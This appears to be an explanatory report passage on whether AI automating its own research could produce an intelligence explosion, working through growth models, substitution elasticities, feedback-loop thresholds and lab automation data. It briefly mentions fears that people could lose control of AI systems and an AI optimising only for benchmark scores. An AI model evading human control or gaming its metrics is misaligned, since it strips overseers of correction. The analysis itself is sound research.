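Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much faster a whole job gets when only some of its steps speed up. It gives a first estimate of how much faster a laboratory could work if AI did the coding and people did the rest.

Take a research project that used to last 100 days. AI does a share s of the work k times faster, and the remaining share, 1 − s, takes as long as before. The project now takes (1 − s) + s/k of its old time, so

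speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If a project takes 100 days and AI does 60 days' worth of the work 100 times faster, that part shrinks to 0.6 days. The other 40 days don't change, so the project takes 40.6 days and is about 2.5 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only another 0.6 days. More generally, if AI does a share s of the work k times faster, s/k approaches zero as k grows, and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − s), which depends only on the share of the work left to people.

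| Share of the work AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |

Giving AI more of the work therefore increases the speed-up much more than making the AI faster. Raising its share of the work from 60 to 80 per cent nearly doubles the speed-up, whereas making it 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times adds little more than 1 per cent.

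The maximum speed-up can still be large. At 20 times the old pace, a year of progress would take about 18 days. But the laboratory would get this speed-up only once. To keep accelerating, it would have to keep reducing the work left to people.

Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, but a researcher may change how she works once coding takes almost no time. Instead of spending a week deciding which of 50 training settings to test, she may have the AI test all 50. Machine work would then replace some of her judgement, and the 40 days may shrink too.

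### How easily one task replaces another

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. When it is below one, a shortage of one input eventually limits output, however much of the other is added. When it is above one, enough of one input can make up for having almost none of the other.

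Suppose AI multiplies the work done on a share s of the tasks by k, while people do as much as before on the rest. If each task's weight equals its share of the original working time, research speeds up by

((1 − s) + s × k^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes k^s. For an AI that does 60 per cent of the work 100 times faster, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up | Ceiling for an infinitely fast AI |
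|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| 1 | 15.8 | none |

With an elasticity of one, the same AI speeds up research by 100^0.6, or about 16 times. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law and again gives a speed-up of 2.5 times.

That agreement is partly a coincidence, because two differences between the formulas cancel out. Amdahl's law allows no substitution but assumes people can move on to the next project as soon as AI has finished its part. The formula with an elasticity of 0.5 allows some substitution but keeps people's effort on each task fixed.

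According to Tadepalli, no estimate of the elasticity between research tasks exists, so nobody knows which row describes AI research. Models of AI-driven growth usually use a value between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how machines and labour replace each other in the wider economy. In this example, that range would put the ceiling between 2.5 and about 6.

### Weak links in the production of ideas

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked what happens when machines take over the tasks that produce new ideas. They started from the economist William Baumol's observation that farming and manufacturing became so productive that their share of the economy shrank, while the share of services that are hard to speed up grew. Overall growth then depends increasingly on the slow sectors. Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research, which they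 treat as a large set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, meaning that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another.

In their model, a single step of automation produces a one-time gain. If machines take over only coding, research output rises, but the long-run growth rate normally stays the same. Machines become more plentiful until the tasks left to people determine the pace of research.

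The outcome is different if automation continues. Suppose 100 researchers do 100 tasks, and machines take over half of the remaining tasks every year. The laboratory hires nobody, but the number of researchers per remaining task doubles every year, from one to two, then four, then eight. Aghion and colleagues show that this can sustain steady exponential growth with a constant number of researchers if the supply of machines grows fast enough.

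How much more an explosion requires depends on the elasticity. If it is below one, the model by Aghion and colleagues explodes only if machines take over every task. If it is exactly one, the model can reach a finite-time singularity with half the tasks automated in both research and goods production, provided some other parameters are high enough. (The published proof contained an error, but the economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct one.) If it is above one, accumulating machines is enough to cause an explosion even without further automation, because researchers are no longer essential. Aghion and colleagues see this result as a reason to think that the true elasticity is below one.

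Even an AI that did all the thinking might not remove every bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and are limited by thermodynamics. Economic growth has not accelerated in that time. If some essential physical process cannot improve much, even a superintelligence might not accelerate growth.

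Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a rule that a laboratory could check against its own accounts. When machines get slightly better at the tasks they already do, the percentage speed-up in research equals the percentage improvement multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. If machines account for 30 per cent of spending, making them 10 per cent better speeds up research by about 3 per cent. Later improvements help less, because the machines' share falls as money moves to the slower human tasks. The share rises again when machines take over new tasks.

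Some historical evidence suggests that automating more tasks matters more than improving machines at the tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks "weak links" because even infinite output from some of them would leave total output finite. They estimate that productivity growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks. This figure is rough because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines took over and when, a step they call "heroic".

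In Jones and Tonetti's projections, automation leads to more ideas, which improve the machines and lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent to only about 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If even 3 per cent of tasks do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

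These dates are a poor guide to AI research, because Jones and Tonetti model an economy that includes kindergartens and building sites. AI research takes place mostly on computers, so machines could take over its tasks much sooner. Their more useful conclusion is that a self-reinforcing process can still accelerate very slowly while a few essential tasks are left to humans.

### Efficiency and capability

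Tadepalli's October 2026 paper applies this kind of model to a laboratory with a fixed number of people and chips. It departs from simpler growth models, which treat all research labour as one quantity. In those models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two ways in which AI progress feeds back into research:

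- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much work AI does on those tasks for each unit of computing power used to run it. Better work at the same cost also counts as efficiency.

The table shows how the two interact in a laboratory with 100 human researchers. It gives the laboratory's total research capacity for an elasticity of 0.5, and the columns correspond to different amounts of AI labour. Both capacity and AI labour are measured in human researchers, so capacity without AI would be 100.

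| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Unlimited |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 200 | 510 | 611 | 625 |
| 80% | 200 | 962 | 2,155 | 2,500 |
| 95% | 200 | 1,100 | 8,677 | 40,000 |

When only efficiency improves, the laboratory moves from left to right along one row. At 60 per cent, the first tenfold increase in AI labour raises capacity from 200 to 510, but the next adds only about 100 more. Capacity can never pass 625, because people still have to do the other 40 per cent of the tasks. With L human researchers and a share α of tasks that AI can do, the limit is

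L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

This is higher than Amdahl's ceiling of 250 because tasks can partly substitute for one another and people can move to the work that AI cannot do.

When only capability improves, the laboratory moves down one column of the table. With AI labour of 1,000, capacity rises from 510 to 962 and then to 1,100, where it stops. By then AI can do 95 per cent of the tasks, but the laboratory still has only 100 people and AI labour equivalent to 1,000 more. Learning new tasks spreads the same computing power over more tasks without adding to this total.

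If both improve together, capacity can go from 200 to 962 to 8,677. Whether that becomes an explosion depends on how fast each improves compared with the rising difficulty of research. Let A be the level of AI technology. Efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to A^−μ. The number β describes how quickly further advances get harder, and λ is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. An explosion then requires both

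λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double the labour the AI supplies, which is the usual threshold for returns to research effort. The second requires each doubling to also more than double the limit set by human tasks. If either condition fails, growth does not keep accelerating, however fast the other quantity grows.

Tadepalli uses recent data to test both conditions. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year, and AI efficiency about 2.5-fold. On these figures, each doubling of research effort multiplies AI efficiency by about 2.1, just above the required 2. But the efficiency figure is an average of four estimates, which range from a gain of less than 10 per cent a year to one of more than threefold.

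Capability is harder to measure because no complete list of research tasks exists. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli combines this with data on how human working hours divide between short and long tasks, and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. If people had 40 per cent of the work left, one doubling would leave them 16 per cent and another about 6 per cent. At that rate, capability improves more than fast enough.

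Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Only efficiency was too slow in 37 per cent, and only capability in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The firmer result, in Tadepalli's view, is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it was the slower channel in 80 per cent of simulations.

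That result is uncertain, partly because the estimate of how much work lies in long tasks is based on only 15 tasks of more than four hours, all from test suites with a clear scope and automatic scoring. It also assumes that an AI able to do an eight-hour task can do every shorter one. Deciding to abandon a line of research may take only ten minutes, yet it could be among the last things AI learns to do well. The share of work left to humans would then shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests, and capability could turn out to be the bottleneck after all. The result could also be wrong in the other direction, since AI with far better research judgement than any person would count only as more efficient at that task.

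An AI that automates instructions only in the narrow sense of executing steps people give it is a case of efficiency without capability. New versions can execute the same steps faster, more cheaply and in more copies, but people still have to do everything else. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices at great speed while people decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In Tadepalli's model, a laboratory using this kind of AI gets a one-off gain, possibly a large one, and then levels off.

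This conclusion depends on an elasticity below one. The researcher who tests all 50 settings instead of choosing among them replaces judgement with execution. If that always worked, the elasticity would be above one, and efficiency alone could be enough for an explosion. But testing every setting takes many more experiments, and the laboratory would need chips to run them.

### Computing power for experiments

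Even if AI did all the thinking, a shortage of computing power for experiments could delay progress. Tadepalli's model leaves out this constraint. If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips, running more automated researchers leaves less computing power to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can replace experimental compute. It might if researchers chose their experiments better or learned more from small ones, but perhaps not if ideas eventually have to be tested in experiments that use a lot of compute. They consider an explosion from software alone possible if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above one. If it is below one, an explosion in their model would require discoveries to make further discoveries so much easier that even a constant number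 of human researchers would cause one, which they find fairly implausible.

An elasticity below one could still allow a large temporary speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. If the elasticity were 0.5 and labour and computing power had equal weights, the speed of progress could at most double.

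To estimate the real value, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using a great deal more computing power per employee, that suggests that the two can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu estimated the strength of this response in two ways and got opposite answers:

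| What counts as the second input besides labour | Estimated elasticity | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Total research computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour can largely replace it |
| Number of experiments at the size of a frontier model | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labour cannot replace it |

An elasticity cannot be negative, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates differ because frontier models grew so quickly. If a calculation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models need a hundred times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. In the first version, companies bought more computing power as it got cheaper, whereas in the second they kept paying for full-size experiments as the price rose, as if they had no substitute for them.

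The data are too weak to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run stayed the same.

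Whitfill and Wu report broadly similar results when they change the period, leave out some companies or calculate wages differently. But when they calculated the price of computing power another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of one.

The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict what will work in a frontier model. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a laboratory could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but may learn less from small experiments as frontier models grow. A fixed advantage from using small experiments would not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments,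 which is a form of research judgement.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly, which would show how far extra labour can make up for less computing power. A laboratory might, for example, randomly assign research teams different amounts of computing power and different numbers of human or automated researchers, then compare the improvements they find.

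To decide between the two versions, the trial would also have to vary the size of the model each team is trying to improve. Teams with the same staff and chips could work on models 10 or 100 times apart in size. They should make similar progress if total computing power matters, but the teams with larger models should fall behind if the number of full-sized experiments matters. The laboratory would then have to test the teams' best ideas at frontier scale, along with some that had looked poor in small experiments, to find out how often the small experiments were misleading. Those final tests would be expensive, but without them the trial would rest on the same kind of extrapolation it was supposed to check.

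## When AI progress would sustain its own acceleration

For an intelligence explosion to occur, AI that speeds up research would have to lead to AI that speeds it up further. If AI made a laboratory's research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, that would not be an explosion, though Ord warns that a decade of ordinary progress every year could be dangerous in itself.

Fast AI progress is weak evidence that the progress sustains its own acceleration. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models speed and self-sustained acceleration separately. In the simplest version of his model, a laboratory that hires more researchers or buys more chips progresses faster, but this doesn't change whether one improvement leads to a larger one. Another laboratory could reach the point where one improvement does lead to a larger one while its progress still looked ordinary.

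### Three links in a loop

Cunningham and colleagues find the threshold by tracing how one improvement leads to the next. A discovery makes algorithms more efficient, so the same chips can train a more capable model. That model adds to the laboratory's research effort, which combines human work, automated research and experiments, and the extra effort leads to more discoveries.

Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes the next model 2 per cent more capable, and each per cent of capability adds 0.4 per cent to research effort. Effort then rises by 0.8 per cent. If each extra per cent of effort eventually raises efficiency by 1.5 per cent, the original gain leads to a further gain of 1.2 per cent, then one of 1.44 per cent, and so on. But if each extra per cent of effort raises efficiency by only 1 per cent, the further gains are 0.8 per cent, then 0.64 per cent, and they eventually die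 out.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore:

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Because the three numbers multiply, a strong link can make up for a weak one, but a link close to zero breaks the loop. If AI only executes steps that people give it, the middle link is probably the weak one, because running the same scripts better adds little once other work limits the laboratory's progress.

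The return to research already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Studies of software, including a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest that ideas are getting harder to find there too, as in Thorstad's examples from drugs and chips. If research effort stayed fixed, progress would slow, so AI has to add effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

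### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues can estimate two of the three links from existing data. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips of frontier laboratories, which gives a return to research of about 1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale for comparing models across many benchmarks.

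The missing number is e, the proportional increase in research effort that comes with each extra point:

1 × e × 6.5 > 1

A laboratory gains 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, the base of natural logarithms. The condition holds if e is above 0.154. This is a logarithmic rate, and it means each point has to add about 17 per cent to research effort. At that rate, the 7 points gained by tripling efficiency are enough to triple research effort, and AI can replace a year's growth in people and chips.

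Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic has since published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its staff reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have needed to make research almost 12 times as productive.

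A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. At 9 per cent a point, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to further gains of about 0.6 per cent, then 0.36, then 0.22, and so on, which add up to another 1.5 per cent. If the loop stayed that strong, a laboratory that kept adding people and chips at a steady rate would eventually progress two and a half times as fast as it would without the loop, and then hold that pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed is therefore compatible with a loop that cannot sustain acceleration on its own.

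### How much the inputs could change the answer

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the threshold moves a long way with the estimate of algorithmic progress. They list several estimates, which differ partly because some cover only pre-training and others cover the whole development process. The table shows what each would imply if research effort tripled every year:

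| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training at frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | Whole process | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | Whole process | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent a point would already be enough. But research effort may have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because nobody outside the company knows how large the share is. If effort grew faster than they assume but algorithms did not improve faster, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

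The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. That figure also measures how much more people get done, whereas e covers the whole research effort, including experiments. Labour may make up a third of that effort, roughly the share of salaries in one estimate of the cost of developing a model. If so, and if the elasticity of substitution is one, quadrupling labour productivity would multiply research effort by only 1.6, or 3 per cent a point.

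However, an average since early 2025 may understate the value of the latest points. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, but could be soon.

They also describe a way to estimate e without relying on people's reports of their own productivity. Existing estimates imply that running about 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model is as useful as improving the model by one point. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives e. On the higher estimate, the share would have to be about half for e to reach the threshold. On the lower one, e would fall just short even if the whole research budget went on running them. No laboratory publishes the share, and the estimates rest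 on work from 2023, so the calculation is more a reason to ask for the data than a conclusion about whether the threshold has been reached.

The 6.5 figure also has a weakness, because it comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power and holds only if better algorithms improve a model in the same way as more chips. Some discoveries help large models much more than small ones, so a laboratory that stopped adding chips might gain less from them. But researchers may have made such discoveries because laboratories kept building larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit smaller training runs.

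### When only part of AI progress speeds up

The calibration treats capability as one quantity, but the loop depends only on the narrow ability to improve AI. A model could become much better at AI research while gaining few points on a broad index like ECI, or it could gain many points from skills that a laboratory doesn't need. The index may therefore not reflect a change in the loop.

Algorithmic efficiency could also accelerate while broad capabilities slow down. Suppose each 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 1.2 per cent, so efficiency accelerates, but also weakens the response of broad capabilities to further gains by 0.3 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for broad capabilities subtracts the second number from the first. Here 1.2 − 0.3 is 0.9, which is below one, so broad capabilities improve more and more slowly.

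AI could overtake people at optimising algorithms while a shortage of data held it back in other areas. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not be enough for AI to master work whose answers can't be scored cleanly and automatically. But narrow progress could also spread to other areas. For example, an AI system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

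The narrow loop can weaken as well, and this is what brings a growth spurt to an end. Numbers for the earlier example of training in two equal parts show how. Each part starts at 50 units of computing power, and AI doubles the efficiency of the second in every round:

| Round | First part | Second part | Total | ECI points gained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.9 |
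| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 50 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 50 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 0.4 |

The AI achieves the same doubling in every round, but the fourth adds only a fifth as many points as the first. Each new model is therefore barely better at research than the last, and progress slows even on the part that AI can improve.

Even where results are easy to check, AI's gains may not last. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study of the nanoGPT speedrun, where human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. An agent found its first improvements for less, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive.

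### What would follow full automation

The calculation is simpler if AI does all the research, because progress then accelerates whenever the automated workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson measured this balance with a quantity Tadepalli calls their "returns-to-software parameter". Chan and colleagues use a closely related measure, the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above one, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

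Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research are all above one, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. But the 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above one.

To see how fast progress would accelerate, Chan and colleagues use a standard growth equation, in which A is the quality of AI software:

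dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ reflects the gain from adding researchers, β reflects the growing difficulty of research, and r is λ/β. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months in all, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

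Nine doublings make the software 512 times as efficient, close to the 700-fold gain for GPT-2-level models between 2019 and 2026. The estimate therefore assumes that r stays above one through all nine doublings, with no shortage of data or computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below one because computers have physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

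A λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers working at once more than doubles their progress, whereas Ord's account of the same kind of model caps λ at one because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is one and r stays the same, the time rises from 17 months to about 23. That is still very fast, but the difference shows that r alone does not determine the speed.

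Chan and colleagues list reasons why r could be too high or too low. The historical data come from years when laboratories were also adding chips very quickly, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to research may have depended on the chips, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training. They also leave out the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what many mediocre ones cannot, which would make gains in capability worth more than the calculation assumes. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people named on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

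### Why the two results are compatible

The 9 per cent figure measures what AI adds to research today, while people still do much of the work, whereas the estimates of r describe what would happen after AI had taken over all of it. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency doubles the effective number of researchers, so the second and third links multiply to one, and whether progress accelerates depends only on r. Those two links currently multiply to about 0.6 on Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

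Someone can therefore believe that AI progress does not sustain its own acceleration now but would after full automation, when AI could do more of the research. Putting Chan and colleagues' r straight into Cunningham and colleagues' formula would be a mistake, though, because r counts only researchers as research effort, while the formula also counts computing power.

### Adding chips and money to the loop

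All these calculations leave out the chips and money that better AI could bring in. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself after AI research is automated. The odds are about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are subjective judgements, and the two chip loops are slower than the software loop.

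Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain acceleration on their own can sustain it together. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in either software or chips leads to a further gain of 0.6 per cent in the same area and 0.5 per cent in the other. Neither could sustain acceleration alone. But if both improve by 1 per cent, each then gains another 1.1 per cent, and the process speeds up.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two kinds of feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. In the technological kind, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In the economic kind, higher output pays for more research. They derive a general condition under which growth in the model becomes faster than exponential, which is that the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

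In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a finite-time singularity within six years. This suggests that an explosion might not require machines that can do nearly everything, although the simulation still assumes that AI does all software research, including the research judgement.

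The result also depends on how easily machines can replace the work that people still do. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. A fixed 5 per cent would then be a poor guide, since the share of tasks automated would have to keep rising. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

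When Cunningham and colleagues add economic loops to their model, they assume that spending on chips and data rises in proportion to output, so if AI raises output by 10 per cent, laboratories add 10 per cent more chips each year than they otherwise would. In practice, adding chips also requires electricity, capital and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

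Burtsev applies similar reasoning to a group of laboratories. Each laboratory's own loop may be too weak to sustain acceleration, but laboratories hire each other's staff, reuse each other's software and learn from each other's discoveries. An advance at one can speed up research at another, whose results later help the first. The group can then cross the threshold even if no member does on its own, so measuring the loop inside a single company could miss the acceleration.

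### How long each generation takes

A model that reaches infinity within six years makes the strong assumption that generations get shorter. If every generation takes the same time, like the monthly rounds of Ord's squaring rule, the model never reaches infinity. But if the first generation takes six months to build, the second three months, the third one and a half, and so on, infinitely many generations fit within a year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12.

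Generations can keep getting shorter without infinitely many of them fitting into a finite time. Suppose they take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, and so on, each lasting six months divided by its number in the sequence. These times also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit, passing a year during the fourth generation. Only finitely many generations therefore fit before any given date. On the first schedule, by contrast, even a small fixed improvement in every generation would add up to infinity within the year.

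Ord doubts that laboratories can keep shortening the time between AI generations, because the fastest improvements cover only a small part of the work. An AI system might rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software contributes only a little to making AI better at research, and the gains would probably run out if the model stayed the same. Better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

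An intelligence explosion can still happen if the generation time stops falling. Suppose each generation doubles capability, and the time it takes falls from twelve months to six and then to three, where it stays. Capability then grows sixteenfold a year instead of doubling, so each year brings as much progress as four years did before, without a singularity. Ord considers a path like this plausible, with acceleration followed by steady growth at machine speed, until AI approaches some limit and progress levels off.

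The same problem affects Chan and colleagues' 17-month figure. By the ninth doubling, efficiency doubles in about two weeks, whereas a training run can take three months or more. Both can be true because one run can use several doublings' worth of discoveries at once. But in the equation, every discovery enlarges the research workforce immediately, while in practice some will help only after a laboratory has trained a new model. Chan and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could get around this delay by continuing to improve the same model after its main training run, or by using more efficient training to finish each run sooner. They don't know how much either would help.

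In Burtsev's model, the delay limits acceleration. If a gain leads to another 1.5 times as large after a six-month development cycle, gains can grow by at most half every six months. Adding researchers brings the laboratory closer to that limit but not past it.

### What Chan and colleagues conclude

Chan and colleagues think a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible and that a coherent path to one fits the existing evidence, which they describe as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They agree that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the threshold, but expect that newer systems are getting close. Extending recent trends, they suggest that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects lasting several months.

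Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. It does not account for whether so many researchers would have enough computing power left for their experiments.

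Forecasters were more cautious when METR surveyed them in August 2025, more than a year ago. It asked about the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The median expert said 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 8 per cent.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before the evidence is conclusive, because an intelligence explosion could move faster than ordinary policymaking. They fear that people could lose control of AI systems, that dangerous capabilities could arrive before defences against them, and that one company or state could gain far more power than its rivals. They argue that governments should consider ways to limit how quickly companies scale up automated research, and should strengthen institutions that would have little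 time to adapt.

Their first priority is better information, so they suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending figures would fill the largest gap in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. Ord would also have companies report the generation time, separately for pre-training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. He warns that even good measurements over a short period cannot show whether an acceleration will continue. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, that growth would fit a path to a singularity and a path that stays finite at every date equally well.

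## What AI laboratories have automated so far

Whether AI is close to sustaining the acceleration of its own progress depends partly on what it already does inside the laboratories. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, whose reporting Chan and colleagues describe as incomplete and uneven. AI appears to contribute enormously to coding but far less to the overall pace of progress. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, where staff who use the newest model say they have become about twelve times as productive. An outside evaluator thinks the company's models are improving roughly twice as fast as before.

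### Who writes the code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the figure at 90 per cent or more, but that also counts scripts and experimental code. The company considers its 80 per cent figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because some of the remaining code came from other programs rather than from people.

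In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, Google says that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses it. Neither statement includes a share comparable to Anthropic's.

The share of code Claude writes also doesn't show how much the engineer specified. Claude's lines count the same whether she dictates every step or asks only for a result, so the 80 per cent figure mixes instruction execution with task automation. It doesn't measure speed either, since an engineer could let Claude write everything and then spend as long correcting the code as she would have spent writing it.

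In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes were useful but did not save four years of work.

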